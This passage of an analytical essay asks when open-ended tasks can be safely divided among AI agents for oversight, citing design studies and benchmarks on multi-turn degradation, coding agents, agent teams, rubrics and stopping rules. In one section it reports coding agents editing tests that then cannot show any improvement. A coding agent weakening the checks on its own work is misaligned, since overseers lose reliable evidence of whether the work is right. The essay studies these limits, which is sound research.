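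Wentworth takes his evidence from ordinary business. A shop owner knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer knows the law, but he expects that an owner who knew both would usually end up with a better contract than the two of them together. In his view, people have found no general solution to this problem, despite having had centuries and strong financial reasons to find one. An engineer who joined the discussion described teams of ten that could design better devices than any one member, but only because they constantly explained things to one another. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which a specialist who knew only lasers would not have thought of.

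Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, replied that the failures of human organisations may not carry over to a tree made of copies of one AI system. Employees have different interests even when they mean well, and their time is expensive, so organisations limit how many people they use to coordinate the others. The AI copies might have neither problem. Dai noted that economists explain much of the inefficiency of firms by conflicting interests, and that most of their explanations would fail without this assumption.

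Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and did not compete for credit, and that they still had many coordination problems. Another participant described housemates who trusted one another, yet spent hours each week early in the COVID-19 pandemic negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They replaced the rules with a charge for each unit of infection risk someone brought home, and most of the negotiation stopped. The difficulty had been finding out how much each activity was worth to one person and how much it burdened the others. Dai granted that such work is laborious, but thought this mattered less if labour was practically free. He was sceptical of the scheme for other reasons, and claimed only that Wentworth had not justified his confidence.

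Shah added that an AI model has to learn a good way of coordinating only once, whereas a human organisation has to teach it to every new employee. Wentworth agreed and said that, if the scheme's success depended on this, researchers should make testing it with people a high priority. Cooperative copies that are easy to run would make it easier to repeat failed attempts and to check pairs of branches. They would help less with the laser, because that solution needed one person, or at least one conversation, to combine knowledge of lasers and algorithms, and no one had been selfish or too busy.

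### Subproblems that leave no parts behind

Dividing a problem can be useful even if nobody can combine the answers into a solution. A participant in a related discussion gave the example of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. While looking for it, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant listed smaller properties that a good method ought to have. He invented systems that had one property each, then systems that combined several, and finally found one that had them all. Solving these subproblems taught him what to look for, but the finished method has no components that correspond to them.

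This helps people who want to make discoveries, since they can split up the search for an answer even when the answer itself can't be split up. It helps an overseer less, because someone who had carefully checked each of the earlier systems would still have had to check logical induction as a whole.

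## Whether solved parts stay solved

Simon expected the architect in his example to finish the house, even though later decisions might disturb earlier ones. Rittel and Webber thought that society never finishes with a planning problem. In effect, they disagree with Simon about how often later work undoes earlier work.

### How much reopening a job can stand

A small calculation made for this report shows why the frequency of reopening matters so much. Suppose a worker solves ten subproblems in turn, and each new solution has a probability *p* of reopening each earlier one. The second solution can reopen one part, the third two, and the tenth nine. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 chances, so the first pass causes 45*p* reopenings on average.

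The worker then has to repair these parts, and a repair can do damage too. If every repair can reopen each of the other nine parts with the same probability, it leads to 9*p* further repairs on average, and each of those leads to another 9*p*. As long as 9*p* is less than 1, the expected total is

45*p* × (1 + 9*p* + (9*p*)² + …) = 45*p* / (1 − 9*p*).

| *p* | Parts reopened in the first pass | Expected repairs in all |
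|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.45 | about 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.25 | about 4 |
| 0.08 | 3.6 | about 13 |
| 0.10 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 1/9 | 5 | no finite number |

Doubling *p* from 5% to 10% multiplies the repairs by eleven, and from one in nine upwards the average has no limit.

The calculation assumes that every pair of parts has the same *p*, that the chances are independent, and that the worker notices each reopened part and repairs it after the first pass. It counts two reopenings of the same part as two repairs, even if one would do. It also ignores what designers learn from repairs, and the fact that a house's floor plan affects nearly every other part while its garden wall affects almost none. The exact figures therefore mean little, but a small change in how strongly a job's parts interact could plausibly turn it from manageable to endless.

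The limit on *p* also depends on the number of parts. With *n* parts, it is 1/(*n* − 1). If *p* is 1%, the average number of repairs is about half a repair for ten parts and 4,950 for a hundred. Dividing a job into smaller parts therefore helps only if each part also becomes less likely to disturb any particular other part.

### What designers do with finished parts

Vinod Goel and Peter Pirolli, of the University of California at Berkeley, recorded professional designers thinking aloud in a project that ran from 1987 to 1992. Architects designed an unstaffed post office for the campus, mechanical engineers designed its automatic postal machine, and instructional designers planned lessons in a word-processing system. Each designer worked alone for a few hours from a short brief. The experimenter played the client and answered questions but volunteered no information.

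The researchers split the transcripts into statements of about eight seconds each and grouped them by the part of the design they dealt with. The designers worked in bursts, each centred on one part. Pirolli calls these parts "leaky modules" in *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (1992), because a designer working on one part sometimes had to make assumptions about another, or leave the first unfinished and turn to the second. Designers coped by committing only partly to each decision until they had seen more of the rest of the design.

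Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, compared three of these sessions, one from each profession, with two older recordings of students solving a puzzle. The students had to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, knowing only that D is 5. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column makes R odd, and the left-hand column makes it greater than 5. The columns constrain one another by logic, so a solver cannot ignore a carry.

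The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and made about 83 of the 1,122 possible connections between them, or 7.4%. One of the students divided the puzzle into its six columns and made 6 of the 30 possible connections, or 20%. Goel concluded that the parts of a design are less densely connected than those of a puzzle, and that designers can manage so many parts because they can partly choose which connections to attend to.

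This seems to support Simon, but the percentages are a misleading guide to whether solved parts will be reopened. The calculation above depends on how many other parts a change disturbs. Each of the architect's parts had 2.4 connections on average, against one for each of the student's columns, so by that measure the post office is the more interconnected job. It stays manageable only if most connections can be noted without redoing anything. Goel did not count how many connections led to changes.

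His other findings support Simon more clearly. Designers usually kept a partial solution and developed it, while a student who found that he was on a wrong path had to start again on another. Goel also found it hard to tell the design sessions from the puzzle sessions at the level of single steps. Pirolli and a colleague wrote a program that imitated one of the instructional designers, using about 300 rules and opening a smaller problem space whenever it could not carry out a step directly. Simon had no such program in 1973. But the researchers fitted this one to a single session, so it does not show that the same methods would work on another.

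The designers may have kept their partial solutions because they had little reason to abandon them. Goel gives this as one explanation, since a design breaks few rules of logic and is never simply wrong. The post office was also never built, so the designers never saw customers use it. Sessions of a few hours also leave out the family quarrels and neighbours' objections that reopen real designs.

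One observation supports Rittel. The designers sometimes stopped and tried to change the task by shifting the client's expectations, so that the problem better fitted what they already knew how to do. An architect whose client wants a new house may persuade him to renovate the old one, whereas a student who proposed different letters for the puzzle would not be solving it. Pirolli also describes an experiment in which Goel let some industrial and graphic designers sketch freely and restricted others to precise drawings. Those who sketched produced more alternatives and more often saw a new meaning in something already on the paper, as when a light bulb becomes a human head. Designers get some of their ideas this way, but it can disrupt a plan in which the original part has already been assigned to somebody.

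For *Creativity in the Design Process* (2001), Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross recorded nine experienced industrial designers thinking aloud as they worked on a litter system for Dutch trains. They concluded that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, with each changing the other. For example, a designer who thought of collecting newspapers separately then saw the rest of the litter as a different problem. The study shows that a good idea can change how a problem is formulated even when one person works alone, without opponents. It doesn't show that these changes continue indefinitely, since the designers produced their concepts within the session.

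### Facts that arrive one at a time

An AI model can receive the facts of a problem gradually, even when the facts themselves don't change. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 ordinary instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising, and split each into pieces. In one task, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user asks how long he will need, then reveals at most one fact per turn. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will get three hours. When it learns about the melting, it has to change its answer to five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

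The 15 models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest at the time. Their scores were on average 39% lower than when they received the full instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The models' best attempts became only slightly worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. They tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then stick to it.

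These problems were tame, and the simulated user knew everything from the start, so the experiment is not evidence about planners. But it does test the process Simon described, in which new information enters the problem space and replaces old information. The models often added the new fact without discarding the answer that the fact had made obsolete. Repeating all the facts at the end raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it reached when it had all the facts at the start.

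Later work suggests that a model's own earlier replies contribute to the drop in performance. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the drop depended heavily on the model and the task. They then replayed finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". This improved results by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

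The harm may be concentrated in a few replies. The researchers picked 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result, though most replacements changed nothing. Some of these improvements may be luck, because each conversation had already failed and got several chances to come out better. Still, the result resembles that of the relay of programmers, in which one wrong line of code survived to the end of the longest chain.

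The drop also occurs outside the original six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports it for questions that require several linked facts, whether or not the model can look things up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. This apparently milder drop may not be comparable, because the later requests were different tasks and the researchers warn that their scoring cannot isolate the effect of depending on earlier conversation.

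### Programs that have to grow

Programming is a harder test because the solver has to build on its own earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems that each grow over three to eight stages. At each stage, a coding agent (an AI system that can write and run code by itself) receives a new specification and the code it has written so far. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching programs. The first version only has to match text in Python files, the third has to recognise grammatical patterns in the code, and the fifth has to handle Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built everything around Python then has to rewrite much of its code.

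None of the 15 models tested completed a single problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This strict score includes the tests from all earlier stages, so an early mistake can make every later stage fail too. GPT 5.5 scored 28.1% on the tests for what each stage added and 66.8% on the tests for functions that the specification explicitly described.

The researchers also measured how much of each program's complexity was concentrated in a few overgrown functions. They scored each function by multiplying the number of independent paths through it by the square root of its length in lines. A function with 12 paths and 100 lines scores 12 × 10 = 120, and one with 3 paths and 25 lines scores 15. They defined erosion as the share of a program's total score that comes from functions with more than ten paths, so a program with one function of the first kind and eight of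 the second has an erosion of 0.5. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 programs from public repositories, most of them presumably written by people. The comparison is rough because a sampled change to a public program is not equivalent to a stage in a test.

Erosion differs from reopening because a function can keep giving correct answers while it becomes harder to extend, much as Rittel and Webber's computerised office worked well but made the next reform more expensive. Warning the agents against bloated code made their code tidier but no more correct. With such a warning, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and its strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

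*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on problems taken from the histories of 53 software projects. The problems were 73 features that developers had extended in two to ten stages. Ten coding agents built each feature in the same order. The agents kept the memory of their earlier work, but nobody told them whether a stage had passed its hidden tests. They passed 62.7% of first stages and completed 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

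Most of this fall can be explained without supposing that solved parts later break, because passing several stages in a row is harder than passing one. When Opus 5.5 had passed every stage so far, it passed the next one 79.2% of the time. The features had 3.6 stages on average, and 0.836 × 0.792^2.6 is about 0.46, close to the 49.3% of features it completed.

Later work rarely broke what already worked. Of the runs in which every stage had passed the tests of its new functions, only 7.3% failed the corresponding tests of the whole feature at the end. Of the runs that passed those final tests, 3.3% had damaged an older part of the program. Most of the successful runs were probably short. If they had two to four stages, they had one to six pairs of stages, and 7.3% per run works out to roughly 1% to 7% per pair. At that rate, the ten-part calculation would give fewer than ten repairs.

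The damage came from parts that were wrong from the start. Agents got the next stage's new functions right 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one. The gap was nearly as wide when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. Errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of later failures. Agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages after a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

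The calculation of repairs assumed that the worker notices when a part needs attention. Simon feared that the worker would not, like the architect in his account who forgets the furnace when he enlarges the windows. FeatureArc suggests that failing to notice is the greater danger for coding agents, at least when they get no outside help. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) offers similar evidence. In that paper, software agents overlooked their own mistakes but often recovered because error messages and similar feedback revealed them. Agents that operated ordinary computer applications noticed their errors but got stuck because the applications gave them less information about what had gone wrong.

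### One agent or several

So far each model has worked alone. If parts interact strongly, giving them to separate agents should worsen the results, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that it sometimes does. They compared single agents with four kinds of team. Members of the first had no contact with one another, members of the second reported to a coordinator, members of the third talked directly to one another, and members of the fourth did both. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, team and task, all with the same computing budget.

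On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent (for example, solving 54 problems out of 100 instead of 30). On a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. One analyst can look up a company's debts while another studies its sales, and neither changes the figures the other is reading. In a game like this, however, two agents might each plan to use the same piece of wood.

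Teams whose members had no contact also multiplied errors 17.2 times by the researchers' measure, compared with 4.4 times for teams whose coordinator checked the results. Task structure was far from the only influence on scores, though. The researchers' statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in scores, although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it.

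The equal budgets make this a fair test of efficiency but a poor test of factored cognition. Wei Dai defended the scheme by arguing that coordination might not matter much if labour were practically free, but here every message between agents used up effort that could have gone into the task. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse wherever a single agent already got more than 45% right. As models improve, they will pass that mark on more tasks, so there will be less reason to divide work for performance, though an overseer may still want it divided because she has to check it.

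### A million moves

The most extreme division succeeded on a task with a very long chain of dependent steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent that went wrong once in a thousand moves would make over a thousand mistakes.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson and colleagues gave each move of a puzzle to a separate call to a small language model. Each call included the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. The researchers requested each move several times, discarded answers that appeared unreliable, and accepted a move once it led the alternatives by a set number of votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

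Each move in Hanoi depends on the one before, just as in the planning game where teams did badly, so long sequences cannot be the reason division fails. But in Hanoi a few lines of text contain everything the next worker needs to know, and no later move can show that an earlier correct one was a mistake, so *p* in the calculation is zero. The researchers also supplied the rule, so the workers did not have to work out how to divide the puzzle. The result shows that voting can make very long chains of small steps reliable once somebody has structured the problem. It is little help when the worker must first find that structure, as in finding out why people are poor.

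### What better models may have changed

Stronger models make fewer mistakes in each part, but they do not seem better at finding the mistakes they have made. In FeatureArc, Opus 5.5 scored 79.2% at extending a feature that was sound so far, compared with 61.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Yet Opus overlooked its earlier failures in 95.2% of the stages that followed them, and DeepSeek overlooked its own in 96.6%. Later parts still inherit fewer mistakes when the model is stronger, so a job with five parts may now be safe to divide even if it was not a year earlier.

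Training may help too. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) describes coding agents trained on specifications whose requirements depend on one another. They had higher average scores on four benchmarks than agents trained on other sets of problems, and they more often went through repeated cycles of checking and correction. But they also produced three to five times as much reasoning text as before the training.

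These findings concern the kind of shifting problem Simon described, in which the requirements already exist somewhere but reach the solver late. In each AI experiment, the researchers fixed the requirements before the model began, and no answer could change what the user wanted. Dorst and Cross's designers, by contrast, changed the problem by working on it, and the parent changed it too when she saw the drawings and discovered that she disliked open-plan rooms.

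People who use coding agents at work often make follow-up requests. Wang and colleagues found them in 43.5% of 8,728 sessions at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Of the first follow-ups, 30.1% added a constraint, 19.7% clarified a requirement and 17.9% asked for the program to do more. These labels don't distinguish users who had forgotten to mention a constraint from those who discovered it only when they saw what the agent had built.

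## Whether anything shows that the work is right or finished

In the programming experiments, the researchers used hidden tests to check whether each stage worked. No such tests exist for a family's new house or a city's new freeway. Simon expected an architect to acquire tests for one part at a time, but Rittel and Webber thought a planner never gets one for the whole plan.

### Three ways to lack a test

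People who complain that a task has no test may mean that no machine can check the result, although any competent judge can. Two teachers who know a chapter will usually agree on whether a pupil's summary of it is faithful, even if neither can write down a procedure for deciding. Others may mean that competent judges disagree. Two librarians may differ over whether replacing a reading room with computers improved the library, and still differ after a year of using it. Others may mean that the work can be judged only by its consequences, which come late or cannot be undone. Everyone wants a storm drain to keep the streets dry, but engineers may wait 50 years for a storm heavy enough to test it, and if it fails, houses flood.

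A task that lacks only a mechanical check, such as writing a summary, is ill-structured by Simon's first criterion. It isn't wicked, because an overseer can pay a teacher to read the summary. Rittel and Webber had two other difficulties in mind, as when many people have an equal right to judge a freeway and its effects last for decades.

Disagreement supports their view only if it persists after the work is checked again carefully. Two teachers may mark the same summary differently because one of them was tired, and rereading it would resolve the disagreement.

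### Passing the tests and being fit to use

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared automatic tests with human judgement of the same programs. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average, and Claude passed the developers' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could accept without substantial further work.

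Four of those 15 attempts had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three broke rules on formatting or similar matters. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. These were large projects with strict standards, and a less demanding team might have accepted more. Any maintainer of the project would also notice most of the faults, so the gap between passing the tests and being acceptable mainly shows that the tests covered too little.

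In the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three software projects decided whether they would accept 296 patches, or proposed changes, that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every AI score by 0.68. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time therefore scored 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

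Maintainers rejected some of the human patches, which suggests that they disagree with one another, though mostly about details. They judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. Some of the disagreement may come from the experiment, since the issues were old and the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

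A maintainer who rejects untidy code is partly predicting how hard it will be to change in a few years. The study measured that prediction but not whether it was correct, because the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical and nobody could find out whether the patches they accepted would have caused trouble later.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, and these tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. METR's maintainers checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected valid patches, though OpenAI reports similar cases in the same benchmark.

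Tests that an agent writes for its own work deserve more suspicion. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents made to try to speed up programs. The agents edited tests in more than a third of these changes, but only one change in nine included a performance test. In most of the accepted changes that had tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show any improvement. *SWE Atlas* (2026) guards against this by requiring an agent's new tests to pass on working code and fail when the part they are supposed to test is disabled. This shows that the tests respond to the right part of the program, though the user may have wanted that part to do something else.

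### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents work that nobody had written tests for. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers. An agent tried to answer each question in its own paper, and the original authors, who had spent months on the same question, reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

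One question was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from their training examples. The agent had to design an alarm that detects a loss of accuracy without access to the correct answers and is not triggered by harmless changes in the data.

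Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and access to the web. Each could also send its draft to an AI reviewer that received only the finished paper and the conference's review form, and to three outside AI review services.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a fault in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer prose. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

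David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality, saw no principled reason for the agent's choice of five traits, which included "cheerful" and "verbose". The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list typical of it. Africa thought this might be circular, because the training could raise the count without changing the personality more broadly. According to the paper, the method also did no better than an existing alternative under a fair comparison.

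Viet Nguyen reviewed the paper on the alarm. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen compared this to "proof by example". He knew from his own work that those signals do fail, but the agent's conclusion did not follow from its observations. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, which Nguyen thought largely repeated earlier work. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

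A competent researcher would recognise most of these faults, and the AI reviewer recognised many of them too. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a different approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside services. Their main difficulty was therefore that they did not know which parts of the useful criticism mattered most, rather than that they lacked a mechanical check. It is less clear that the AI reviewer could have told them when to stop, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

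Two papers are a small sample, and each had only one reviewer. Both reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question in their own way as lead author of an earlier paper. Africa said in a side comment, which he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent had missed the point of his paper. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed the second one towards writing up a failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. They repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw similar faults, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

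The experiment does not show how far other experts would have agreed with the reviewers. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, but only 12 are the same. They disagree on 26 papers and both reject 62. The second committee thus rejects 62 of the 75 papers that the first rejected, but accepts only 12 of the 25 that the first accepted. Two clear rejections are therefore stronger evidence than two narrow acceptances would have been.

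### Turning "good" into a list

A rubric replaces the question of whether work is good with a list of items that a judge can grade separately. Some items may matter more than others. In *SWE Atlas*, for example, an AI judge grades new tests on coverage, placement and two kinds of convention, but only the coverage items affect the final score.

Suppose a village asks for a report on whether to buy a minibus or keep hiring one. The rubric for the report requires the yearly cost of owning a minibus, the daily cost of hiring one, the number of days the village used one last year, a source for each figure and a clear recommendation. The report gives £9,000 a year, £120 a day and 30 days, cites a source for each, and recommends buying a minibus to save money. It satisfies every item in the rubric, but 30 days of hire cost £3,600, so the village would spend £5,400 more a year by following the advice.

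The village could add an item requiring the recommendation to follow from the figures. A judge could then catch the mistake, but only by reading the figures and the recommendation together, which brings back part of the overall judgement that the rubric was meant to replace. The village also cannot list a problem nobody has thought of, such as the only qualified driver moving away in the spring.

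*RubricAtlas* (2026) separates whether a report is complete from whether its argument is valid. It collects the analyses that experts usually include in a certain type of report, then checks which of them a new report contains. It leaves the validity of the argument out of the combined score because its general rules for judging arguments need further validation. The minibus report could count as complete by this kind of measure.

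*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more detailed rubric makes AI judges agree better with experts. Two experts rated each of 45 research reports written by AI systems, and five AI models judged the same reports with increasing amounts of help. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

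| What the AI judges had | Correlation with experts | Agreement with experts on pairs of reports |
|---|---|---|
| No detailed criteria | 0.63 | 68% |
| Broad headings | 0.66 | 77% |
| Headings and 101 detailed items | 0.64 | 76% |
| All of these, with expert guidance on the task | 0.73 | 84% |
| Experts compared with each other | 0.81 | 79% |

Adding the detailed items to the headings did not help. The judges improved, and agreed more with one another, when they also had a specialist's guidance on what an adequate report on that particular question should contain. On pairs of reports, they then agreed with the experts slightly more often than the experts agreed among themselves.

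The specialists could write this guidance because Han and colleagues had built the tasks from difficult exam questions with known answers. A planner who asks why people are poor has no known answer to check a report against. An educator and a doctor could each write guidance for judging the planner's report, and the same report might score well under one set of guidance and badly under the other.

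Experts often disagree even on more ordinary questions. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them preferred the same report 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Their agreement was 0.503 on law and regulation but only 0.348 on the arts, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A system that learned to write rubrics from these choices picked the experts' preferred report 65.7% of the time.

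The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for such systems and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. The ceiling may be higher, because a system that always picked the majority's favourite would match a given expert on all the unanimous pairs and two-thirds of the others, or about 86% overall. The experts also chose separately, so the figures do not show how many disagreements discussion would have resolved.

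Experts may find it easier to agree on the items in a rubric. In *CompareDR* (2026), three reviewers all agreed in 93% of decisions about whether to keep, revise or remove a proposed item. The comparison is loose because the reviewers were judging something different, and they would have agreed often if nearly all the proposed items were obviously acceptable.

### How an agent decides to stop

Even a judge who can reliably pick the better of two reports may not know whether either is finished, yet an AI agent has to stop somewhere. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys 17 frameworks, the software that runs a model on a task in repeated steps. In some, the run ends when the model replies without calling another tool, and in others when it issues a special command declaring the task complete. A framework may also limit the steps or the budget, but the survey classes such a limit as a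 backstop, not as evidence that the work is done.

A second model can review the work before the agent stops. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) considers this weak evidence if the reviewer only finds the answer plausible, and considers a checklist that the agent approves for itself weak evidence too. It proposes that a separate program check the agent's evidence against a contract that states what the task requires. This is a sensible safeguard for an agent booking a flight under £300, because somebody can write the contract before the work starts. A contract for the family's house would need to include requirements that the family hasn't discovered yet.

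Agents have trouble stopping even on tasks with a definite test. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied about 6,000 runs in which coding agents repaired real programs. The agents could run the project's existing tests but were scored on hidden ones. After its first passing test, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands. In the simpler of two agent frameworks, these commands accounted for 42% of the run's cost, and in 80% to 87% of cases the model then submitted the patch it already had.

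One simple rule is to stop a run once the same patch has passed twice. On 386 new runs, this saved 23% of the cost but lowered the success rate by one percentage point, though the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than two points. The loss depends on how many runs the rule stops, how often the agent would have changed its patch afterwards, and whether those changes would have helped. Suppose the rule stops 60 runs out of 100, and the agent would have changed its patch in 24 of them, repairing four and breaking one. Stopping early then loses three successes. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so the rule improved the results.

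With hindsight, Yang and colleagues could have saved 73% to 90% of the cost, about half of it by stopping as soon as a patch was correct and half by abandoning runs that never succeeded. But they could identify the correct patches and failed runs only by looking at hidden tests, and a planner has no such tests to look at afterwards.

An agent may also fail to act on what it knows. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models recognised that their search results were useless but rarely stopped searching for that reason. The paper recommends that the surrounding software count the useless results and enforce a limit.

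The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a budget, their own assessments of their work and feedback from a reviewer, but they still stopped at poor times. Both Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its AI reviewer rejected its work again. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

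### Good enough

Simon used the term "satisficing" for accepting something good enough. The person choosing sets a level and takes the first option that reaches it. Suppose a woman wants at least £4,000 for her car. She refuses £3,500 and £3,800, then accepts £4,100. She doesn't need to find out whether the next buyer would have paid £4,500. Simon also expected people to raise their level when good options come easily and lower it when they don't.

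The seller has a stopping rule, but she chose it herself. Rittel and Webber had already observed that planners stop when they decide a plan is good enough, which is satisficing. They objected that nothing in the problem determines what counts as good enough. This hardly matters for the car, because it belongs to her and anyone can see that £4,100 is above her £4,000 minimum.

Having a way to show that the work is right or finished matters more when somebody else has to accept the result. The agent working on the alarm failed to build one from the model's internal signals, then tried to show that nobody could. Lowering its aim let it finish a paper, but Nguyen's standard for accepting one stayed the same.

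Satisficing does offer something new where people disagree, because they need to agree only on something tolerable, which is easier than agreeing on what is best. Of the three residents whose votes went round in a circle, the first ranked no construction last, the second the freeway and the third the railway. If each will tolerate only a first or second choice, every option is unacceptable to somebody. But if the first resident becomes willing to tolerate the no-construction option, all three can live with it, although they still rank the options differently. However, satisficing gives them no way to decide who should give in, since the first resident could just as fairly ask the third to tolerate the railway.

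Setting a level that counts as good enough helps less when the consequences come late, because the planner can compare only a forecast against that level. A city may decide to accept any storm drain that its engineers expect to overflow no more than once a century. The engineers can then stop designing, but if they have misjudged how rainfall is changing, they may not find out until houses flood.

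## Which open-ended AI tasks are wicked

People call many tasks open-ended only because they are long and an AI agent does them without step-by-step instructions. A manager could divide some of these tasks almost as safely as the clerks' column of figures, while others are more like the undecided family's house. The table applies the four requirements for decomposition to six open-ended tasks.

| Task | Statement in advance | Parts that stay solved | Accepted test | Affordable retries |
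|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem with a proof checker | Yes: someone has written the theorem in a formal language | Yes: later work cannot make a proved lemma false | Yes: a computer checks every step | Yes: a failed proof costs only computing time |
| Porting a large program that has a test suite | Mostly: the old program shows what the new one should do | Mostly: conflicts arise where parts share data | Mostly: the tests and the old program's output cover a great deal | Yes: the old program keeps running meanwhile |
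| Building software for a client whose wants emerge | No: the client learns what she wants by using early versions | Partly: a new wish can change finished parts | Yes, with a single client, who can accept or refuse | Mostly: mistakes cost more once the software holds real records |
| Conducting a research project | Partly: early results often change the question | Partly: measurements survive, but their importance may change | Partly: experts recognise bad work more reliably than they rank good work | Mostly: researchers can repeat experiments within a budget |
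| Doing alignment research | Partly: researchers can state particular failures, but not everything they want from a system | Partly: a remedy may fail in a new model, or when models interact | For experiments, mostly; for arguments about future systems, no | In the laboratory, yes; after a dangerous release, perhaps not |
| Answering "What are the risks of deploying this AI system?" | No: people affected differently count different things as harm | Partly: measurements survive, but some lose their meaning | Only for the measurements | Partly: the owner can withdraw the system but not its effects |

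Only the last task is wicked as a whole. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is partly wicked, but a large part of it is not. Building software for one client is ill-structured but rarely wicked.

### Theorems with and without a certificate

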